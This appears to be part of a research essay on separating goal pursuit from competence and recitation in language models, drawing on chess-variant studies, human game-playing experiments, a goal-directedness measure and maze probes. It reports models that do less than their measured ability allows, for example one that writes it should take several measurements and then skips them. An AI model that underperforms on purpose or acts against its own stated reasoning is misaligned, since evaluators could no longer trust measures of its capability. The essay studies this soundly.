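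Choosing positions where the best move in ordinary chess loses under atomic rules is a sensible way to look for memorised moves, but it makes the comparison unequal, because the tempting move is wrong only under atomic rules. A strong human player would probably also do worse in positions chosen for their traps than in positions where the natural move is right. A fairer control would measure losses in ordinary chess positions where an equally natural move is a blunder.

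A ratio also doesn't show how large the losses are. A player that loses 2% of its winning chances per move under ordinary rules and 8% under atomic rules has a ratio of 4, and so does one that loses 15% and 60%. The first plays decent atomic chess, while the second plays it very badly. The ratio also doesn't measure how often a model played the old best move, which would be the most direct sign of recitation. A model that avoided that move but chose another bad one would also raise the ratio.

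Co and Konuganti also removed the rule from the prompt, and the models' performance collapsed. A model that only recited ordinary chess would play the same moves whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so recitation can't be the whole explanation. One would expect the same collapse from a player pursuing the win, because it can't allow for explosions it doesn't know about.

Giving the models more room to reason reduced their losses under atomic rules, although they still did worse than in ordinary chess. This improvement fits limited competence, since a player with limited search can drop its old first guesses when it gets more time. Extra time would make no difference to a player that had only a fixed stock of moves.

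Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to recall useful material, so the improvement might reflect better memory, though not of ordinary chess. Co and Konuganti chose positions where the best ordinary move is a blunder, so better recall of ordinary chess should have made the results worse. The extra reasoning must have helped the models either to apply the atomic rule or to recall something about atomic chess, which people play online and write about. Either way, the models chose moves better suited to the rules in force.

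So the improvement is evidence that limited competence explains part of the drop, but it doesn't establish how much, because the gap never closed. The rest could come from too little thinking, from first guesses that were hard to override, or from a failure that more thinking doesn't fix. Co and Konuganti describe a possible example of such a failure. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a move is bad under the new rule just before the model plays it.

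The ratios come from single moves. Nobody in this experiment played a game of atomic chess to the end, and the models had no chance to respond to the consequences of their own blunders.

### Play no better than random

In a January 2026 study, which they later extended to more models, Pleiss and colleagues kept the rules of chess and varied how familiar the positions were. They used three groups of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the second group, a program played ten random moves for each side from the usual start, and the researchers discarded any position that appeared in the database. For the third, the program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

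The models had to name the strongest move in each position. Pleiss and colleagues scored the answers by centipawn loss, which measures how much worse the move made the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum. The table shows results for two of the later models when allowed little or no reasoning before answering.

| Model | Familiar positions | Random moves from the start | Randomly placed pieces |
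|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues judged the quality of the legal moves alone by comparing them with those of a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost about 26 centipawns on average, roughly a quarter as much as random ones. With randomly placed pieces, neither GPT-5 nor its predecessors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did better than random. This result is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it rests on at most 30% of the models' moves in these positions, since the rest were illegal.

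Play at the level of a random program is the hardest to interpret. If a player does clearly better than random, something is steering its moves in a direction that helps it win, even if only copied habits. Results clearly worse than random can also be informative, because something must be leading the player to bad moves. In atomic chess, for instance, a player might keep making captures that blow up its own queen, and that pattern would show where its moves came from. But an average that matches a random program's could come from a player with no aim, one that wants to win but can't make sense of the board, one that is pursuing something unrelated to winning, or one that alternates between good moves and terrible ones.

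In one example position from the study, White is in check and should move its king to safety, because Black can then no longer stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored the check and proposed an illegal knight move. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check but answered it by capturing with the knight, which loses to a queen check. The random program happened to choose the same capture, so it received the same loss of 992 centipawns as GPT-5, even though the model had identified the check.

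Across all the scattered positions, moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by about 65%, to 299 centipawns. GPT-5 still lost an average of roughly a knight's value per move, but this was a large improvement for a model whose legal moves had looked random. It seems more natural to conclude that GPT-5 could do little to achieve its goal without reasoning than that reasoning gave it the goal.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies what the models have memorised. They calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but by only 3.8% in scattered ones. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the scattered positions were harder. If a position requires a long calculation, the first thousand tokens won't help much, however general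 the player's method is.

Their comparison with a chess engine makes this alternative more plausible. Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations, so it almost certainly chooses moves by their expected outcomes. With two seconds per position, its average loss was 3.91 centipawns in its best group and 53.73 in its worst, about fourteen times as much. GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning was about sixteen times as high in scattered positions as in familiar ones. The engine played far better throughout and never made an illegal move, but a steep proportional decline evidently isn't limited to players without a goal. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

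For this reason they regard the illegal moves as their more robust finding, since the rules that decide what is legal are the same in every position. The illegal moves do show that the models failed to apply those rules reliably, but they are poor evidence about goals. A player reciting moves from ordinary games would often name a piece that isn't there, but so would a player who was trying to win and had lost track of the board. The prompt told the models that an illegal move counted as a failed attempt, so a player trying to do well had every reason to avoid one.

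Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 1,024-token limit on its answer in 200 of the 500 scattered positions. Each time, it had begun by reasoning in free text, although the instructions asked for only a move and a short justification in a fixed format. Pleiss and colleagues counted a truncated answer without a legal move as an illegal move, on the grounds that the model had disregarded the instructions. Without the truncated answers, its rate of illegal moves in this group falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. They warn that the remaining positions aren't a random sample, and the rate is still very high. But the model received some of the worst possible scores for answers that were cut off while it was still writing about the position, and it is hard to count those scores as a sign that it had no interest in finding a good move.

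Low scores on unfamiliar games can also go out of date quickly. Pleiss and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-3, a set of games new to the player, as a sign of current models' limits, because the leading models scored below 1% when it came out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every one of its environments. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

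These were different models, so the rise doesn't prove that the ones tested in March were pursuing the aim of each game. Training could have given their successors a goal as well as more ability. But the rise does show, within eight months, that the early scores weren't a fixed trait of language models. The same model's score can also change with the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

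## How people play games they have never seen

The chess studies would be easier to interpret if their results were compared with those of players who almost certainly want to win. People who are new to a game can provide this comparison. Someone who has read the rules and will earn money by winning has a good reason to try, but may still play badly.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied such beginners with over 1,000 participants and 121 two-player games. All the games are variants of tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid and usually try to get a certain number in a row. In 41 games, including tic-tac-toe itself, only the board size and line length vary. The other 80 also have an unusual rule. For example, diagonal lines might not count, one player might begin by placing two pieces, or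 the second player might need a shorter line. In ten of the games, a player who completes a line loses.

### Forecasting a game before playing it

In one experiment, 238 people each read the rules of ten new games and, without playing them, judged how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. They thought about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on a practice board. In an earlier version of the study, *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) found that many people used this board to play against imaginary opponents, often far from perfectly.

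Collins and colleagues explain the forecasts with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It plays a few quick games against itself, six in the main analysis, and averages the results. To choose a move, it looks one step ahead and gives every empty square the score

2^a + 2^b + 2^(1 − d)

Here a is the length of the line the move would make, counting only lines that could still grow into a winning one, plus 1 if the move wins. The number b is the length of the line the opponent would have made by playing on the same square, which measures how much the move blocks. It is reduced by 0.5 unless the move stops an immediate win, because people tend to favour attack over defence. The number d is the move's distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1.

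When three in a row wins, completing the line adds 2^4 = 16 to a move's score, blocking the opponent's third piece adds 2^3 = 8, and making a pair adds 2^2 = 4. The model then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to e raised to its score. A move that scores 8 points more than another is about 3,000 times as likely, so the model rarely misses a win that is one move away. But the score covers only the lines that the move makes or blocks. If the opponent's next move creates two threats at once, the model can block only one and loses.

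The Intuitive Gamer is therefore a weak player with a clear goal. It also applies the current rules, so it gives no credit for a diagonal line in a game where diagonals don't count.

The Intuitive Gamer's forecasts closely matched people's. Collins and colleagues measured the match by R², the share of the variation in people's average forecasts that a model accounts for. The Intuitive Gamer reached 0.81, about the same as the 0.82 reached when one half of the participants predicted the other half's forecasts. A model that moved at random reached 0.47. Models that played better than the Intuitive Gamer also matched people less closely. An expert model that searched about five moves ahead reached 0.65, and Monte Carlo tree search reached 0.60.

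People's forecasts were sensible but imperfect. For 78 of the games, the researchers knew or could estimate the result of perfect play (a win for either side or a draw), and people's average forecasts pointed to that result about 69% of the time.

These results concern judgments about games, and people can forecast a game well without wanting to win it. Participants judged what would happen if both players played "reasonably", which a spectator could do as well as a player. The good fit suggests that people imagine players who try to win but don't look far ahead, though it doesn't show whether people themselves play that way.

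### Playing for the first time

Collins and colleagues tested this with 302 other people, who played each other online. Each person played five new games and tic-tac-toe, once each, and earned $0.50 for every win but nothing extra for a draw. They had to spend at least five seconds reading the rules but had no time limit on moves. The experiment used 40 of the new games and recorded 9,892 moves, from whole games rather than just the openings. The paper reports 1,808 matches, but 302 people playing six games each in pairs make only about 900, so it seems to count each match once for each player.

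The Intuitive Gamer again did best. It typically assigned the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did, and about twice the probability of random play. On a board with 20 empty squares, that would be roughly 10% instead of the 5% from random play, so individual moves remained hard to predict. The fit became much worse when the researchers removed either the value for making lines or the value for blocking them.

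The participants' results were also far from those of perfect play. On crowded boards, people sometimes seem to have missed a winning move or a necessary block. People who are offered a prize for winning can evidently still misunderstand how to win. Some people in pilot studies were confused about which lines counted, so the researchers added a sentence to the rules saying that horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines all did.

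When Collins and colleagues treated each person's moves as a mixture of the three models, the Intuitive Gamer had the largest share for 259 of the 302 players. Some of the others played more like the expert model, and some more like the random model. The paper describes the random model as an unmotivated player, but the people whose moves resembled it had the same instructions and prize as everyone else. They may have been clicking through to finish sooner, or they may have been trying and failing to find a sensible plan, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone.

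The Intuitive Gamer model also fitted people's play poorly in some of the games where completing a line loses. In these games, making a longer line isn't progress, and no equally simple measure replaces it. Boredom is unlikely to explain the poor fit. When a separate group of 246 people rated how much fun each game would be, their favourite was one of these games, in which three in a row loses on a five-by-five board. People can presumably still want to win when the model doesn't describe well how they play.

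The comparison has an important gap, because none of the three models represents recitation. Someone carrying over habits from tic-tac-toe would also make lines, block the opponent and start near the centre, which is good play in many of the new games. The fit supports the view that people pursue the win with little look-ahead, but the strength of that support depends partly on our other reasons to think they were trying to win.

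### Chess experts and familiar solutions

Strong chess players can also miss a good move because they have already seen another one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured it under the ordinary rules of chess.

Their first problem could be solved by smothered mate, a famous pattern that takes five moves here, or by a less familiar checkmate in three. The researchers gave 34 strong players unlimited time to find the shortest win. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the shorter solution. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second version.

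| Players | Average rating | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

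Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, weaker. The groups were small, and the comparison between candidate masters and class C players is uninformative because both scored zero. But a second experiment with four other problems gave a similar estimate. When a familiar solution was available, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The weaker groups they were compared with scored 91%, 66% and 47% when no familiar solution was available.

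The players thought aloud, so the researchers could tell that those who settled for the familiar solution had looked for a better one. In the first experiment, these players looked for about as long as the players who succeeded, typically 8 or 9 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the source of the inflexibility "is not motivational".

That conclusion is reasonable as a comparison between players, but it doesn't show that everyone tried as hard as they could. Candidate masters took an average of two minutes to find the short win when the smothered mate was unavailable, but they typically stopped looking after 8 seconds when it was available. Some might have found the shorter win if they had kept looking. They were still trying to solve the problem, but finding one solution probably made further search seem less worthwhile.

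Players may also fail because their attention stays on the first solution they find. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) reports that expert players said they were looking for a better solution while their eyes stayed on parts of the position related to the solution they had already found. They could have been sincere about their aim even though they were not searching where they thought they were. Similarly, a language model playing atomic chess could start from a capture it learned in ordinary chess and then consider only continuations of that capture.

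This parallel has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all of the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The language models in the atomic chess experiment often failed in such positions, so their failures may have a different cause. But the human players had known the rules for years, which makes a blunder easier to recognise. People don't always recognise one, even under familiar rules. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' problems, the familiar move leads to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the best move. All those who missed it found it in the version without the familiar solution.

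### Bridge experts under changed rules

Neither of these research programmes measured a performance drop after a rule change. The beginners had no earlier results in the same game to compare against, and the chess experts played by the usual rules. The closest human counterpart is a 1989 study of the card game bridge by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, in which experts and novices played against a computer under modified rules.

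In Bilalić and colleagues' summary of the results, experts had more trouble than novices with deep changes to the game's structure, but less with changes to its appearance. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes one version as changing the bidding procedure, in which players compete to set the terms for the hand. Experts found it harder to adapt than novices did, perhaps because their learned routines no longer suited the game, but they still outperformed the novices in the modified game.

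Suppose an expert falls from 80 points to 60 after a rule change, while a novice falls from 40 to 35. The expert loses more points but still outscores the novice. A simple explanation for the larger drop is that the expert had more knowledge that depended on the old rules. If the size of the drop instead measured how little a player wanted to win, we would have to conclude that the novice wanted to win more than the expert did.

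Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. This is a fair reason not to use the study as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible within their own field. It also supports attributing weak play under the new rules to a lack of skill rather than a missing goal. But the objection has limits, because the experts kept an advantage, which suggests that much of their skill carried over.

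### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

We credit these players with a goal partly because of evidence outside their moves. The researchers asked them to win or find the best move, some earned money for winning, and the chess players described their search aloud. People can also often tell what someone was trying to do from how the plan failed.

None of this proves that people care only about winning, and a player who wants to win can still prefer to stop. Collins and colleagues' participants could offer each other a draw, and they accepted 83 of 142 offers, although a draw paid no bonus. Their decisions fitted a model in which people weigh the chance of winning against the time needed to finish, and they were somewhat more willing to continue if the game seemed fun.

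Evidence that a language model has the goal of winning is often weaker than it is for a person. A prompt can tell the model to win, but whether that gives it the goal is part of the dispute. It isn't paid, and any reward it received for winning came during training, before the game. It may write that it is trying to win, but it learned from text by people who say such things about themselves. There is even less evidence for the move-copying network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, because nobody told it to win.

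Some programs offer better evidence than people do, because a programmer can directly inspect an objective like AlphaZero's, but no one can directly inspect a bridge player's wish to win.

The human results can therefore show that players who want to win often play badly, but they can't show that a particular language model wants to win. In the earlier example with invented numbers, they are evidence about the assumption that a player pursuing the win would do worse under new rules 85 times in 100, but they give no reason to change the initial 50% chance that the player was pursuing the win. Even the figure of 85 might not apply to language models, because they can fail in ways that people rarely do, such as running out of tokens before naming a move.

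## Measuring goal pursuit relative to ability

A raw score depends on both a player's goal pursuit and its competence. One way to separate them is to estimate how well the player could do with its abilities, then compare its results with that estimate.

Some earlier measures did not account for ability. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on behaviour in small artificial environments. Half of the examples were the best behaviour for some randomly chosen reward, and half were random. They rated a system as more goal-directed the more its behaviour resembled the first kind. By that standard, a player who blunders looks less goal-directed, whether from indifference or from misunderstanding a rule.

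### Scoring a player against its own best

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return within ability − random return)

A return is the total reward from one attempt at a task, and the formula uses averages over many attempts. In chess, a return could be the points a player scores in 100 games. The random return is the average return from picking every action with equal probability. The return within ability is the best average return achievable with the player's level of the relevant abilities. It is usually well below the return from perfect play. For someone who can see only one move ahead, it is the average return from looking one move ahead every time and never being careless.

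A score of 0 therefore means the player does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues call this score capability-conditioned goal-directedness because it takes the player's abilities into account. The numbers below are invented.

| Game | Random return | Return within ability | Actual return | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game | 10 | 95 | 90 | 0.94 |
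| Rule variant, player A | 10 | 40 | 37 | 0.90 |
| Rule variant, player B | 10 | 85 | 37 | 0.36 |

Both players score 90 in the familiar game and 37 in the variant. The new rule makes most of player A's old skill useless, but player A still does nearly as well as it can, so its goal-directedness falls only slightly, from 80/85 to 27/30. Player B could have scored 85 under the new rule, so only player B's drop suggests that something other than a lack of ability went wrong.

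A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the player's abilities. A negative score means that the player does worse than chance, which Everitt and colleagues also call "anti-goal-directedness". That name can mislead, because a player can do worse than chance without wanting to lose. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), small language models played a new strategy game in which they could choose only among legal moves, and they lost most of their games against an opponent that moved at random. A bad habit is enough to explain these losses.

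The measure is also unreliable when a player's abilities raise its return only slightly above chance. If the random return is 10 and the return within ability is 12, an actual return of 11 gives a score of 0.5 and one of 13 gives 1.5, so luck can decide the result. This problem may have affected GPT-5 with minimal reasoning when the chess pieces were placed randomly, since its legal moves were no better than random ones.

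### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues tried the measure in March and April 2025 on eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models gave text commands in a simulated world containing three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones.

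In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would average several readings.

To estimate ability, the researchers had each model do a smaller task, measuring a single block and reporting its height, and recorded the errors. Each simulation then added errors drawn from this task to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and stacked the two blocks with the largest resulting heights. The return within ability was the average true height of these towers over 10,000 simulations. The random return came from stacking two random blocks.

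In other tasks, models had to use all the blocks to build two towers, with the shorter one as tall as possible. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues separately tested whether a model could list the possible arrangements, work out a tower's height, pick the best arrangement from a list and build a specified arrangement. When models had to build the towers themselves, the environment replaced about a fifth of their commands with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times.

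Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were worse than they needed to be. Since the model had stated the better method and extra measurements carried no penalty, ignorance is a poor explanation for why it took so few.

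No model perfectly completed the task that gave the block heights and asked for two towers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built about as well in the full task as when building was all they had to do. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they built nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others in the full task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when instructed to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was clearest with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

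A further test measured persistence. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell at a height the researchers had set in advance. The model was told that strong winds had caused the fall, and it could stop or start again. In one run, an early version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, reasoning that the wind might make building infeasible. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after its tower fell at 11 blocks and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main measure.

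Giving up is ambiguous evidence, though. A builder that badly wants a tall tower may still stop if it believes the wind will knock down the next one too. The number of measurements a model takes is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues note that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements might be a loop rather than persistence.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. However, the highest scores were already close to the maximum. *GDM paper*, a forum post on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the method needs tasks that split cleanly into parts, with results that can be predicted mathematically from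 performance on those parts.

### When the subtasks leave something out

The measure depends most on the assumption that the subtasks capture *all* the abilities the full task needs. Suppose player A's subtasks cover the rules and the effects of single moves but not look-ahead. The researchers might then estimate the return within its ability as 70 instead of 40. Its goal-directedness would be 27/60, or 0.45, so it would seem to be using about half its ability when it was using nearly all of it.

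Combining the parts may itself be an ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model must work out how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of goal-directedness. They read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right plan, although in the two-tower tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether long conversations caused the weaker performance on the whole task, they also led the Gemini models through the subtasks in sequence within one conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task alone, so length did not fully explain the gap. But the researchers were then choosing each next step, and a model that is bad at choosing its own next step would also do better with this help.

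Other studies have found large gaps between what models know and what they do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. In 89% of its written rationales, the model correctly identified the option that the standard formula favours, but it often chose another. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each model correctly named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port.

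Deb and Krishnan scored the models on a scale where 0 is the performance of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 is that of a program that reasons almost ideally from the same information the models see. The models' scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two that scored below 0 had named the problems slightly faster than the other two, but their records suggest that they sometimes spent more on protection than it was worth.

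Those two models seem to have had the goal of keeping costs down but overpaid for protection through bad judgement. The top of Deb and Krishnan's scale accounts for what a model can see, but not for how well it can turn a diagnosis into an order. Comparing a chess player with Fairy-Stockfish on the same positions would have the same limitation.

The estimate of ability can also be too low. If a model is as careless in the subtasks as in the full task, the two results will match and the model will seem fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. They also measure only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that builds a lower tower to keep its answer short is pursuing two goals.

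Even an accurate score near 1 doesn't establish that a player pursues a goal in the sense of choosing moves for their expected outcomes. The chess network that learned to copy Stockfish makes good moves every time in ordinary chess, and its score there might well be close to 1. A player that recites learned moves would stand out only in a variant that it had the ability to play well but played badly. In other cases, distinguishing it from a player that plans requires a closer look at the moves, for example at whether recitation or planning makes them more likely.

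### Mazes of equal difficulty

Another approach is to change the task without making it harder, so that the player should be just as able to do it. Arghal and colleagues did this when they reflected, rotated and otherwise rearranged the 300 mazes for GPT-OSS-20B. Each altered maze kept its original size, wall density and shortest-path length.

The effects on the share of optimal moves were small, and their p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect) ranged from 0.179 to 0.838. A memorised set of routes would probably have suited some orientations better than others, so these results are some evidence against memorisation, though they don't prove that the agent treated the mazes alike.

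The agent was less reliable when the maze contained something that only looked useful. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

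The 75% figure needs context because only about 3% of the agent's moves in the mazes without a door were non-optimal, and it reached the target in 98.9% of runs. A random move would also often bring the agent closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors work and marked as important the rule that the agent needs the key to open a door.

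In both cases, a habit pulled the agent off course while it was still heading for the target, so a similar pull towards familiar captures in atomic chess wouldn't rule out the player having a goal.

Arghal and colleagues also tried mazes in which fog hid distant squares. The agent backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. Even the stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking made some of these mistakes. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they could not easily tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

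### Judging a move by what the player believes

A chess player who thinks explosions spare its own pieces can make a move that is wrong on the real board but sensible given that belief. Similarly, if an agent in a maze wrongly believes the target is to its left, going right would bring it closer but would be harder to explain as an attempt to reach the target. Counting the moves that are wrong on the real board measures the player's knowledge and goal pursuit together. Comparing its moves with its beliefs comes closer to measuring goal pursuit alone.

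To estimate those beliefs, Arghal and colleagues used probes, small networks trained to read information from a model's internal activity. For each square of the maze, a probe predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B represented it as a wall, open space, the target or the agent. Its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. The resulting map was imprecise, but even in the largest mazes it placed the agent and the target an average of less than two squares from their true positions.

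The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but the figure is probably a rough guide. With only four directions to choose from, a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), and most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. The agent must often have had better information than the probe could extract, so the decoded map can't be exactly what the agent believed.

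A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. After the agent had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the agent reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but a path across a grid often repeats the same move, so a probe that detected only the general direction would also beat guessing.

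Reading information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer of the network with activity from a maze where the agent or the target stood elsewhere. The chosen move never changed in 456 attempts, but it always changed when they replaced the activity in all layers together.

In a follow-up study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same model in a maze with a key and a door and found errors that false beliefs don't explain. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six of the model's reports about its current situation stayed correct.

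Okcu and colleagues also measured how much value the agent lost by not taking the best move given its decoded beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, although the decoded beliefs had become less precise. The agent's moves had become more consistent with its preferences. But the researchers inferred those preferences from the agent's own moves, so consistency alone doesn't show that it preferred to reach the target.

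### Applying both methods to a rule variant

For atomic chess, a researcher could start with four subtasks. The first checks whether the player understands the rule, and the other three test what the player can do with it.

| Subtask | Example question |
|---|---|
| Rule recall | Which pieces does an explosion remove? |
| Legal moves | Which moves can White make in this position? |
| Effect of one move | What is left on the board after the bishop takes on f7? |
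| Choice between outcomes | Here are the positions after two different moves. Which is better for White? |

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested how well models could identify legal moves and predict the effects of moves in 35 games described in a formal language. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a completely correct next position in over 95% of cases on average and in 85% in chess. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 15% of cases in chess. If Llama then played chess badly, its difficulty predicting the effects of moves would be enough to explain it, without assuming that it lacked a goal.

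It makes sense to test early whether a player can make legal moves. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on the dice game Ludo, one small model made illegal moves about 40% of the time, so its strategy was hard to interpret. Supplying a list of legal moves removes most of this problem but can make play worse. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that some models given such a list often skipped the analysis and named a move, and that they often found better moves when they had no list. The subtasks and the full game should therefore use the same format wherever possible.

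The subtask results can then give an estimate of the return within ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test position offers one good move and one bad move. A player works out the effects of both moves correctly 81% of the time. When it does, it picks the better outcome 80% of the time, and otherwise it guesses. Using its abilities fully, it would find the good move in 0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 50%, or about 74% of positions, compared with 50% for random choice. If it finds 70% when asked simply to play, its goal-directedness is about 0.82. If it finds 52%, the figure is about 0.08, and a lack of these abilities can't explain the result.

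Whole games would involve more subtasks, including looking ahead, tracking the board over many moves and coming up with good candidate moves. A simulated player with the measured error rates could then play against a fixed opponent, and its average result would serve as the return within ability.

A player's beliefs have to be tested separately from its moves, since someone can excuse any blunder by inventing a false belief. A researcher could ask the player, in a separate conversation, what the board would look like after each capture, and then check whether its chosen move was good on the board it described. The conversation should be separate because the question might prompt the player to notice an explosion it had overlooked.

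Probes could help with networks that can't answer questions. Researchers have used them to read board positions from networks trained on chess or Othello, and have changed a network's next move by editing its internal representation of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) warns that probes can read the board almost perfectly from a network that is probably relying on memorised sequences. One network trained on championship Othello games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

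Matching difficulty is easiest when the rules stay the same. Once neither side can castle, mirroring a chess position from left to right also mirrors every best move. A large drop in performance on mirrored boards would suggest that the player relies on familiar positions. Świechowski and colleagues instead replaced the names in their game descriptions with neutral words or random strings, so that a rook might become a "chair" while the logic of the game stayed the same.

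A real rule change can't preserve difficulty so exactly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that when situations vary in difficulty, measures of what a model tends to do also reflect what it can do. For atomic chess, a researcher could pair each atomic position with an ordinary one in which a random move does about as much damage, the most natural move is an equally bad blunder, and Fairy-Stockfish needs a similar amount of searching to find the best move. The amount of searching is only a rough guide, because a position the engine solves in a fraction of a second can still be hard for a language model that reads the board as text.

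## Reading a goal from move preferences, errors and recovery attempts

Estimating everything a player can do takes many subtasks, and a poor list of subtasks makes the estimate unreliable. Evidence from single moves can be easier to gather, because a player that is trying to win tends to lose differently from one that isn't. An observer can look at which moves the player prefers, the direction of its errors and what it does after a setback. Each is evidence of goal pursuit only if a player without the goal would probably have acted differently.

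| | Player pursuing the win | Player reciting the familiar game | Player choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Favours moves that lead to a win it can foresee | Favours moves that were good under the old rules | Favours no move |
| Errors | Would often have helped if the player's beliefs had been true | Would often have been good in the familiar game | Point nowhere in particular |
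| After a setback | Looks for another way to win | Plays what the familiar game suggests | Carries on as before |

### A game with ten stones

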